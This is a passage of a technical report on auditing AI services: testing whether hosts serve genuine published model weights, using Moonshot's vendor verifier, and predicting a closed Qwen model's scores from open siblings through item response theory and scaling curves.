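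Setting the temperature to zero avoids the seed problem, because the software then always takes the most likely token and the noise has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at this setting to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's outputs were close to those of the 16-bit weights and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, both consistent with what the hosts advertised. The other three hosts' outputs matched less closely. Two of these hosts used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap.

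The temperature-zero check has limits too. A host could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. Some services also don't allow the setting. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that its service enforces a temperature of 1.0 when Kimi reasons. Outputs can also vary at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different outputs. Mixtures of experts such as Qwen3.8-Max are especially prone to this, because the experts that process a token can depend on which other requests are running at once.

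### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Unlike an outside evaluator, Moonshot knows what its own service runs, but it wants to check whether other companies are serving the published Kimi weights properly. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company complains that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently from host to host and offers an open-source test.

The test concentrates on tool calls, the requests a model makes to use a search engine or another program. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* guide describes one version of the test, which sends 2,000 stored conversations to a host and compares the results with stored ones from Moonshot's service. For each conversation, the test checks whether the host's model calls a tool when the official one did. The main score, F1, combines the share of the host's calls that match official ones with the share of official calls that the host reproduces.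 A score of at least 0.73 is a rough pass. The test also checks whether each call is in the required format.

Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72% similarity on tool calls. The cause may often have been mundane. Moonshot investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of running the verifier on a private installation, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, and a faulty one can change a model's behaviour even when the weights are the same.

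Moonshot AI released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6. As EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes, the verifier first checks that a host enforces the right sampling settings by sending requests with forbidden values, which the host should refuse. It then runs five benchmarks covering text recognition, image understanding, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long mathematics test is meant to catch compression damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. Moonshot lists its own service's scores for comparison, including 98.4 on the mathematics test, and puts the running time at about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

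The verifier checks quality but does not test whether P = Q, so a host could serve slightly different weights and still score above 0.73. Outside evaluators can also run the verifier on their own copy of Kimi. If that copy makes tool calls much as the official service does, they have probably set it up correctly, and the service probably runs something close to the published weights. A similar set of stored answers for Qwen3.8-Max would help Alibaba's customers.

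### Why honest services fail

A service that runs exactly the published weights can still fail an identity test, because P and Q depend on everything that affects the output.

System prompts and chat templates are the first things to check. When Gao and colleagues prepared their local copies of Llama 3.1, the standard template inserted the current date, but the hosts' templates apparently did not. The team noticed because the hosts reported a different number of prompt tokens, and switched to an older template that matched. Evaluators can compare token counts on any service that reports them, and a few extra tokens on every request suggest a hidden system prompt or a different template.

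Sampling settings cause similar trouble. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 21 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B, including one run by the model's developer. They had found in an earlier study that the developer's endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written.

Their method allows for such choices. It measures how surprising each response is under the published weights, adjusts a single temperature setting so that the batch as a whole looks typical, and then counts the responses that are still very surprising. The cut-off is the highest count that any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the tester flags a service if more than seven of 200 responses are still very surprising.

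When the test counted presence penalties as legitimate configurations, it flagged the developer's endpoint in 3.5% of simulated audits with short answers and in none with long ones. When it did not count them, it flagged the endpoint in 27% of the short-answer audits. So the endpoint looks like the published weights with a penalty added, but a tester who didn't know about the penalty might well have concluded that the weights were different. The method could not allow for every change. It flagged one host, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

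In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in coding services that offer Qwen3.5-27B. They ran the genuine model in nine legitimate configurations and applied six existing tests. Every test wrongly flagged at least one configuration as not genuine, and the MMD and rank tests rejected the model whenever its reasoning was turned off. Some legitimate changes affected the model's behaviour more than real changes to the weights did. Tolerating small differences therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because testers would accept altered weights and still reject honest services.

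Their solution is to gather several kinds of evidence and reject a service only if no single legitimate configuration could explain all of it. This worked very well in their experiments, but it requires a list of legitimate configurations and the ability to run the model in each one. An outsider testing a developer's service may have to guess what belongs on the list.

If an evaluator can run only the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Max locally, and Alibaba serves the model at 8 or 16 bits, the test may reject the hosted model because of that compression. Comparing the service with local copies at several precisions would help, but the 16-bit copy needs at least 24 processors. Kimi's 4-bit download largely avoids this problem.

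Hidden reasoning can rule out some tests. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that came before it, so a tester needs the full text of that reasoning to score the service's answer under the local weights. If the host withholds it or shows only a summary, the rank test, DiFR and the method of Mei and colleagues can't score the answer properly. The MMD test still works because it compares only the final answers. Filters affect every test, since a service that blocks certain answers will differ from the local copy on those prompts even if the weights are identical.

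Mixed routing, where a host answers most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one, has the opposite effect and can hide a real difference. Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of responses with ones from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by an independent host. With 200 requests, their new test detected the substitution in 33% of short-answer audits and 69% of long-answer ones. The MMD test and the rank test never detected it in short answers once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. When the substitute responses came from the developer's platform, even the new test almost never detected them in long answers.

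Detecting a substitution is easier if the tester can guess what the cheaper model is. *SLICE* (2026) describes a simulated audit that relies on language models being bad at imitating random choice. It uses two prompts for which each model's most common reply is one the other almost never gives, so a single reply is strong evidence of which model wrote it. The tester can keep sending prompts until the evidence is clear.

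### What a failure or a pass means

A failed test shows that the service's outputs differ from the local copy's, with a small chance of a false alarm. The cause could be different weights, a missing space or a different date in the prompt. To find it, the tester can change one setting at a time on the local copy and repeat the test. If adding a presence penalty removes the difference, the penalty is a likely explanation. If none of the changes has any effect, it is safer to treat the two as different models and ask both the same questions to estimate how much they differ.

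A failed test also doesn't show that the difference matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39) between the MMD between versions of a model and the gap in their scores on a programming test. Larger samples don't help, because they make trivial differences easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the data for a test that accepted only one legitimate configuration, its average false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 37%.

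Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test has more power. If a test detects 4-bit compression 12% of the time, passing it is almost no evidence that a host hasn't compressed the model. Testers can measure power by altering the downloaded weights, for example with a little fine-tuning, and checking whether the test detects the change. They can also compare the improved September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max with the August weights. If the snapshot passes, the test is probably too weak to rely on.

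A pass also covers only the kinds of prompts that the tester used. This matters for safety work because a developer could change how a model responds to dangerous requests while leaving most other outputs nearly the same. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that such changes often affect responses to other prompts too, but Lu and colleagues found an exception. They tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B whose refusals had been removed. After they adjusted the MMD test to accept all legitimate configurations, it distinguished this version from the original worse than chance. An evaluator who wants to apply findings about refusals to the hosted model should therefore include prompts that the published model refuses.

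A pass holds only for the day of the test. Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Even a model name that includes a date may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness test run on one dated GPT-4.1 snapshot in September 2025 and again a year later. Nine comparisons together indicated a change (p = 0.005), but none was convincing alone, and the older responses had no record of which model produced them.

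Repeating the whole comparison every week would be expensive, but testers can watch for changes more cheaply. They can save the service's outputs on the first day and use them as P later. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first word. At a temperature near zero, even a slight change in the weights can change which one the model outputs, so the tester needs to buy only one token per request. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also relies on one-token answers, using the characteristic biases in models' answers when they are asked to choose at random. Comparing a service with its own past doesn't require the weights, so evaluators can also use this approach to check whether Qwen4-Max has changed since they last tested it.

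## Calibrating two different models with shared questions

Qwen4-Max is a different model from the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max, so an identity test could only confirm what Alibaba has already announced. An evaluator can still use the older model to predict how the newer one would do on a test that outsiders can't give it. The evaluator asks both models some of the same questions, measures the gap between them, and assumes that the gap is about the same on the test that only the open model takes. There are six steps:

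1. Fix the prompts, tools, token limits and scoring so that both models work under the same conditions.
2. Run both models on a set of shared questions, the anchor items.
3. Estimate the offset, which is the difference between the two models on a common scale of ability.
4. Run the restricted test on the open model. Its questions may be too hazardous to send to the developer, or it may require access to the weights.
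5. Predict the closed model's score, with an interval.
6. Check the method by predicting the closed model's results on shared questions that played no part in estimating the offset.

The restricted test has to produce a success rate. Tracing a behaviour to a mechanism inside the open model, for example, gives the tester no score to adjust. If the tester first fine-tunes the open model to stop it refusing, the prediction describes a closed model with the same fine-tuning, and Alibaba doesn't offer that model to customers.

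### Equal conditions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how it compares models from different developers. For most agentic tests, CAISI uses the same agent software, which lets a model call tools in a loop, and sets a budget of weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less. The budget was one million weighted tokens for a set of hacking challenges and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software.

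Equal token budgets can still exaggerate the gap, because Qwen4-Max seems to need fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max. A tester can set the limit high enough that few runs reach it, and count the runs that do.

A single prompt can also suit one model better than another. CAISI measured mathematics scores 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Trying two or three prompts on the anchors would show how much the offset depends on the wording. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its own setup.

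A tester who has a model's weights can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the options, but a closed model may return only a written answer. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that different scoring procedures can give different patterns of right and wrong answers from the same model. Scoring the written answers of both models is therefore safer.

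If an AI judge grades the answers, it shouldn't be a Qwen model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A Qwen judge would probably favour both the open and the closed Qwen model, and perhaps not equally.

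### Ability, difficulty and the 400-point scale

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare students who sit exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers. The simplest version is

logit P(success) = ability − difficulty

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of its odds, P / (1 − P). A 50% chance has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, and an 80% chance has odds of 4 and a logit of 1.39. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. If a model's ability is 1 higher than another's, its odds of solving any given question are 2.72 times as high.

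CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 points is a tenfold change in odds, so

offset in points = 400 × log₁₀(closed model's odds / open model's odds)

A gap of 120 points means double the odds, and one logit is about 174 points. The scale has no natural zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Comparing two sibling models doesn't require a fixed zero, because it uses only the gap between them.

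### A worked prediction

In an invented example, the open model solves 45% of the anchors and the closed model solves 60%. The open model's odds are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and the closed model's are 0.60/0.40, or 1.50. The ratio is 1.83, which makes the offset about 105 points.

On the restricted test, the open model solves 30% of the tasks, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 1.83 gives 0.79. The tester converts this back to a probability, 0.79/1.79, and predicts that the closed model would solve about 44% of the restricted tasks.

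Adding the 15-point difference in scores would have given almost the same result, 45%. But if the open model had solved 95% of the restricted tasks, adding 15 points would have given an impossible 110%, while using the odds would have given 97%.

CAISI (2026) used the formula to fill in a missing result when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran only some of the tasks in its set of hacking challenges and estimated a score of 32% for the whole set. This was easier than predicting one model's results from another's, because the known and unknown results came from the same model and benchmark.

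### How measurement error enters

All three percentages in the example come from a limited number of questions. The standard error of a logit is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the share solved. With 200 anchors and 100 restricted tasks, the errors are:

| Measurement | Score | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on 200 anchors | 45% | 25 |
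| Closed model on 200 anchors | 60% | 25 |
| Open model on 100 restricted tasks | 30% | 38 |
| Combined | | 52 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the prediction for the closed model ranges from 30% to 58%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the restricted test, so doubling the number of anchors would only narrow the range to 32% to 57%.

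The calculation assumes that the three measurements are independent. But both models answer the same anchor questions, so an unusually hard selection tends to lower both scores. These errors partly cancel, making the true interval somewhat narrower than the calculated one. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption often fails when questions paraphrase one another or depend on the same passage. Ten tasks about one piece of software provide weaker evidence than ten tasks about different ones, so treating them as equal makes the interval too narrow.

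NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model attacks networks in general needs to estimate accuracy on the wider class. Running the same 100 tasks again reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that split the variation in scores into its sources, such as differences in difficulty between questions.

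*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from 41 tasks in one benchmark. Because the test was small, the estimate's uncertainty interval was wider than those of models tested on more tasks.

Having both models answer the same questions also matters. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) kept only eight of each model's answers per task, so different models had often answered different questions. On a suite of 18 tasks, the estimates from an item response method were then off from the full scores by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with nine points when the score on the eight answers was used as the estimate.

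### Why averages only approximate the formula

The formula applies to one question at a time, but the worked example used it on averages. The result is exact only if all the anchors are equally difficult.

Suppose instead that half the 200 anchors are easy and half are hard. The open model solves 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, still averaging 45%. For the closed model to average 60%, its odds of solving each question must be 3.3 times the open model's, not 1.83 times. It would then solve 93% of the easy questions and 27% of the hard ones. The average scores understate the gap because the closed model has little room to improve on the easy questions and still fails most of the hard ones.

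The tester can recover the larger figure by counting the questions that only one model solves. For any one question, the formula implies that

P(only the closed model solves it) / P(only the open model solves it) = the ratio of their odds

The question's difficulty cancels out, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard questions. The expected counts in this example, rounded to whole questions, are:

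| | Closed model solves | Closed model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open model solves | 77 | 13 |
| Open model fails | 43 | 67 |

The closed model alone solves 43 questions and the open model alone solves 13. That ratio of 3.3 corresponds to about 208 points, nearly double the 105 points calculated from the averages. The estimate is less precise because it uses only 56 of the 200 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 100 to 316 points.

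How much this changes the prediction depends on the restricted test. If its tasks are about equally hard for the open model, a ratio of 3.3 raises the prediction from 44% to 59%. If they vary in difficulty as much as the anchors do, the prediction is 46%, because most of the error cancels when both tests use averages. A tester with the weights can find out which case is closer by running the open model many times on each restricted task. The tester then adds the offset to the logit of each task's success rate, converts the results back to probabilities and averages them.

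Tests also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so Ho and colleagues multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by a separate slope for each benchmark. If the restricted test in the original example were half as steep as the anchors, the prediction would fall from 44% to 37%, and if it were twice as steep, it would rise to 59%. Two models aren't enough to estimate the slope of a test that only one of them has taken, so the tester has to run several other open models on both the anchors and the restricted test.

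### Choosing anchor items

Anchors must be questions on which the two models perform differently, and they must use the same skills as the restricted test. Qwen's published scores for Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, two flagships one generation apart, show how much the choice of anchors matters. The last column gives the offset calculated from each pair of scores.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Offset in points |
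|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 21.6 | 56.6 | 270 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Tool use | 49.7 | 72.5 | 170 |
| Automation-Bench | Automating work | 14.2 | 27.3 | 142 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 74.5 | 86.6 | 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 60.6 | 67.7 | 54 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 41.4 | 43.6 | 16 |
| LongBench v2 | Long documents | 65.3 | 66.3 | 8 |
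| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 92.4 | 92.6 | 5 |

A tester who used GPQA Diamond as the anchor would have concluded that Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max were practically equal. Applying the five-point offset between their GPQA Diamond scores to Qwen3.7-Max's DeepSWE score gives a prediction of 22% for Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 56.6%.

Part of the problem is that GPQA Diamond is too easy for these models. CAISI gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for a score of 91.4% on it. If both Qwen scores have errors of that size, the true offset could be roughly 140 points higher or lower than the estimate. To measure an offset to within 50 points, a tester needs about 370 anchors if both models solve about half of them, but more than 1,300 if both solve 92 or 93%. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions, which Ho and colleagues note could keep even a perfect model below 100%.

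Choosing anchors from the right field helps, but the offsets on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE differ by a factor of five even though both test software engineering. Some of that difference may come from the test conditions, since Alibaba ran DeepSWE in two agent programs and reported each model's better result. Still, a tester who took anchors from SWE-bench Pro would have badly underestimated Qwen3.8-Max on DeepSWE.

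The eight offsets have a standard deviation of about 95 points. If the anchors in the invented example came from a mixture of fields, and the offset on the restricted test could differ from theirs by that much, the 95% interval for the closed model would widen from 30–58% to about 19–73%. This range is rough because some of the variation in the table is measurement error, but a tester who ignores differences between fields will be far too confident.

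Correlations between benchmarks can make this problem look smaller than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI test results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. These figures cover models of very different strength, and a much stronger model tends to do better on everything, so they are little help in comparing two flagships released a few months apart. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is 38 points ahead of K3 on long coding tasks and 373 points ahead on exploiting software flaws.

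For a restricted hacking test, the best anchors are therefore hacking tasks that are safe to send to the service, such as published practice challenges. CAISI fits hacking tasks separately from its overall scale. The published DeepSWE scores of Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max differ by 151 points, but the offset on hacking could be much smaller or even negative because, according to Stan, Alibaba removed attack data from the newer model's training.

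Two papers offer rules for leaving out uninformative tests and questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, links older and newer models using only the ten benchmarks that cover both and still separate the recent ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) works with individual questions and counts one as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answer it correctly. Its formula also accounts for the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% on a question with four options.

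The tester should apply any rules for selecting questions to the results of other models, because picking questions that the closed model solved and its open sibling failed would inflate the offset between the two.

Testers can calibrate refusals the same way, using a separate set of anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) counts a safe refusal as a success and estimates each model's safety robustness instead of its ability. To compare languages, it uses the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across them as anchors. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) similarly uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. Choosing anchors for consistency is risky with only two siblings, because it leaves out the questions on which the siblings behave differently, and those may be the best evidence that the offset won't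 carry over.

### Equal averages and different failures

Two models with the same average score can fail on different questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ability estimate doesn't automatically hold across groups of test-takers. Among other things, the questions have to work the same way in each group.

Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B with different post-training differed by only 17 correct answers in total, and by four on a set of 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. Despite these similar scores, one model scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points lower when it was C.

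The basic formula can't represent this, because it implies that the abler model has the better chance on every question. Adding a slope for each question doesn't change that. Luo and colleagues therefore place models and questions on a map and subtract the distance between them:

logit P(success) = ability − difficulty − distance

On a map that places both models and questions, two models of equal ability can do well on different questions, because each has an advantage on the questions nearest to it. Fitting such a map takes results from many models, but a tester comparing two models from the same developer can measure their agreement directly.

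Goel and colleagues describe a measure called error consistency, which starts with the share of questions that both models solve or both fail. Some of this agreement is chance. If the models solve 45% and 60% of the questions and their successes are unrelated, they will both succeed on 27% and both fail on 22%, which makes 49% in all. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

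k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the table of 200 anchors, the models have the same outcome on 144 questions, or 72%, so k is (0.72 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.45. If the closed model had solved all 90 of the questions that the open model solved and 30 others, k would be 0.71. If it had solved only 40 of those 90 and 80 others, k would be −0.27. In all three cases, the open model averages 45% and the closed model 60%, so the offset calculated from those averages is 105 points. But in the last case, the open model's success on a dangerous task would be poor evidence that the closed model could do it too.

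Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers and can use the probability each model gives to each option. If a service doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can give the chosen option a probability of 1. CAPA's expected agreement is lower than error consistency's, because two models that guess wrongly on a four-option question will pick the same wrong option only a third of the time.

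### Whether models from one developer fail alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

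After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. On the second leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. Accuracy could matter more than the developer. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

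Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that stronger models made more similar mistakes. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max may therefore share many failures simply because both are strong, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may share nearly as many with them.

Some evidence suggests that models from the same developer share strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor explains about half the variation in a collection of benchmark scores. A smaller second factor, of borderline statistical significance, distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which do well at agentic tasks and less well at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower than predicted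 on a visual one. If Alibaba's priorities also persist from one model to the next, their effects will partly cancel when a tester compares two Qwen models, which is a reason to prefer a proxy from the same developer.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that, on many benchmarks, there is substantial agreement within model families about which questions the models treat as similar. Agreement was weaker on a few benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, particularly within the Gemma and Phi families.

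### Leaked test questions

A model trained on the anchors may score well on them without having the skill they test. If only the closed model saw them, the offset will be too large and the prediction too high. If both did, their scores may bunch near the top and obscure a real gap in skill. Leaked restricted questions are also a problem because they raise the open model's score from the start. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training data of Qwen3.8-Max, so outsiders can't check it for these questions.

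Testers can write new questions after both models are released and estimate the offset separately on the new questions and on public ones. If the two estimates differ by more than the measurement error, leakage is a possible cause, and the estimate from the new questions is the better guide. CAISI keeps one of its software tests unpublished for this purpose. It rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower on a suite that included non-public tests than DeepSeek's own results had suggested.

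Once a tester has sent new questions to Alibaba's service, Alibaba could train a later Qwen model on them, so each set is most useful the first time it is used.

Models that can use a computer may also find the answers during the test. On NL2Repo-Bench, which asks a model to build a software project, the Qwen team blocked commands that would have downloaded the finished project. A tester has to impose the same restrictions on both models, or one may be able to look up answers that the other can't.

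### Unrelated models as controls

Once the tester has measured the offset, any strong model might predict Qwen4-Max's results as well as its sibling Qwen3.8-Max does. To check whether being a sibling helps, the tester can repeat the procedure with unrelated open models of similar strength, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tester measures each model's offset on the same anchors, then uses the model to predict Qwen4-Max's results on the same held-out questions. The sibling is worth preferring if it more accurately predicts both the overall score and which questions Qwen4-Max gets right.

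Published work suggests that the sibling's advantage may be small for general skills. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses other models' results to predict full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. Almost all its prediction methods did slightly worse when it left out every model from the target's family. Qwen was among the families tested.

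*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Hiding all other models from the target model's provider had no clear effect on the predictions, although one of two error measures came very close to the paper's significance threshold (p = 0.011, against 0.01). Hiding the models whose scores most closely followed the target's, regardless of provider, made the predictions worse.

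The method also provides a baseline that needs no proxy. For 27 newly released models, five known benchmark scores predicted the others with a median error of 4.8 percentage points. That figure is slightly too low because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions. Even so, an evaluator who spends heavily on running Qwen3.8-Max should expect a smaller error than this on any skill that public benchmarks already cover. A proxy is more useful for a restricted skill on which the closed model has no published scores.

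The tester should write down the predicted interval before running the held-out questions on the closed model. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because a wide interval is likely to contain the result anyway. Predicting results in several fields and counting how many fall inside their intervals is a better check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set the width of their 90% intervals from the errors of earlier predictions, and a tester could do the same with sibling models.

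The most demanding check uses two open models from one developer, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, or Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The tester can treat the newer model as closed, predict its score on the restricted test, and then run that test on it privately. If the predictions are far off for open models, the tester has little reason to trust the same method on Qwen4-Max.

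## Differences in size and architecture

Developers often train several sizes of a model with similar methods, and the larger ones usually score higher. An evaluator can run the open sizes on a restricted test, measure how quickly the score rises with size, and extend the trend to estimate the closed flagship's score. Unlike calibration with shared questions, this requires no answers from the closed model. However, it works only if the closed model follows the same trend and the evaluator knows its size.

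### Fitting a curve through one family

The usual measure of size for this purpose is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, because they can't go below zero or above 100%. The curve becomes roughly a straight line if the tester plots the logit of the score against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor. In this invented family, the factor is three:

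| Relative training compute | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 75% | 3 |

If the closed model had ten times the compute of the largest open one, the tester would predict a score of 75%. If the tester knows only that it had between three and 30 times as much, the prediction widens to between 63% and 84%, even if the line relating compute to score is exactly right.

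Outsiders don't have even a rough range for Qwen4-Max's training compute, because Alibaba has disclosed the number of active parameters but not the number of training tokens. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* notes that Alibaba's graph of the training run shows only the percentage completed. If Qwen4-Max trained on as many tokens as Qwen3.8-Max, it used 25% less compute, because it has 71 billion active parameters instead of 95 billion, and the curve would predict a lower score. Alibaba would have needed 34% more tokens to match the older model's compute. Without the token count, a tester can't tell from the curve whether to expect a better or worse model than Qwen3.8-Max.

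Earlier closed Max models are no easier to compare. Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen3-Max has over a trillion total parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it didn't give the number of active parameters, which the calculation also needs. For Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba disclosed neither the size nor the training data.

The open models are also a poor basis for fitting a curve. In the 3.8 generation, Qwen3.8-27B uses all its parameters for every token, Qwen3.8-Max uses 4% of its own, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a different architecture. The Qwen4 generation has only one open size so far. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the tester can't use the fit to estimate how wrong the prediction could be.

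### Observational scaling laws

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a method that uses about 100 public models from many families, so that nobody has to train a new series of models for the purpose. In simplified form, it consists of two equations:

S = θ × log(training compute) + ν

logit(score on the target test) = β × S + α

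S is a model's general capability, estimated from its scores on standard benchmarks. (The full method allows a few such numbers for each model.) The parameters θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. All families share the same α and β.

The second equation doesn't contain compute, so a tester can use it for a closed model without knowing the model's size or training budget. The tester can fit α and β on open models, calculate S for the closed model from its published benchmark scores, and predict its score on the target test.

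Ruan found that abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large models follow a smooth curve already visible in small models. Ruan also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simpler benchmarks.

More recent results fit a single S less well. Epoch AI's general factor explains only about half the variation in its collection of benchmark scores. The two Kimi models are a harder case because K3.1 Pro improved far more at hacking than at coding, so a tester who estimated S from coding scores would have missed nearly all of the gain in hacking. The method works best for skills that improve along with everything else, but a developer can train or hold back a dangerous skill separately.

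### Size and scores in the Qwen3.8 generation

On Artificial Analysis' August index, the open Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, and the older, closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 47. If Qwen3.7-Max is at least as large as Qwen3-Max, it has more than 37 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, which outscored it. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that Qwen3.8-27B was also only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion.

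Part of the explanation is that total parameters exaggerate the difference in size. Qwen3.8-Max has 89 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but uses only 3.5 times as many per token. If Alibaba trained the small model partly on the large one's outputs, the small model also benefited from computing power that isn't counted in its own training budget.

The small model also reasons at length. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that it generated 160 million tokens during the index tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. Longer reasoning can make up for some lack of size, so a score means little without the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the October version of the index. That 23-point gap is much larger than the six-point gap between the two Qwen3.8 models.

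The August scores suggest that a small new model can be a better stand-in for an old flagship than its size would indicate. They don't show that it is nearly as good as the new flagship on every test, and the gap between the two is much wider in later versions of the index.

### Scores from different versions of the index

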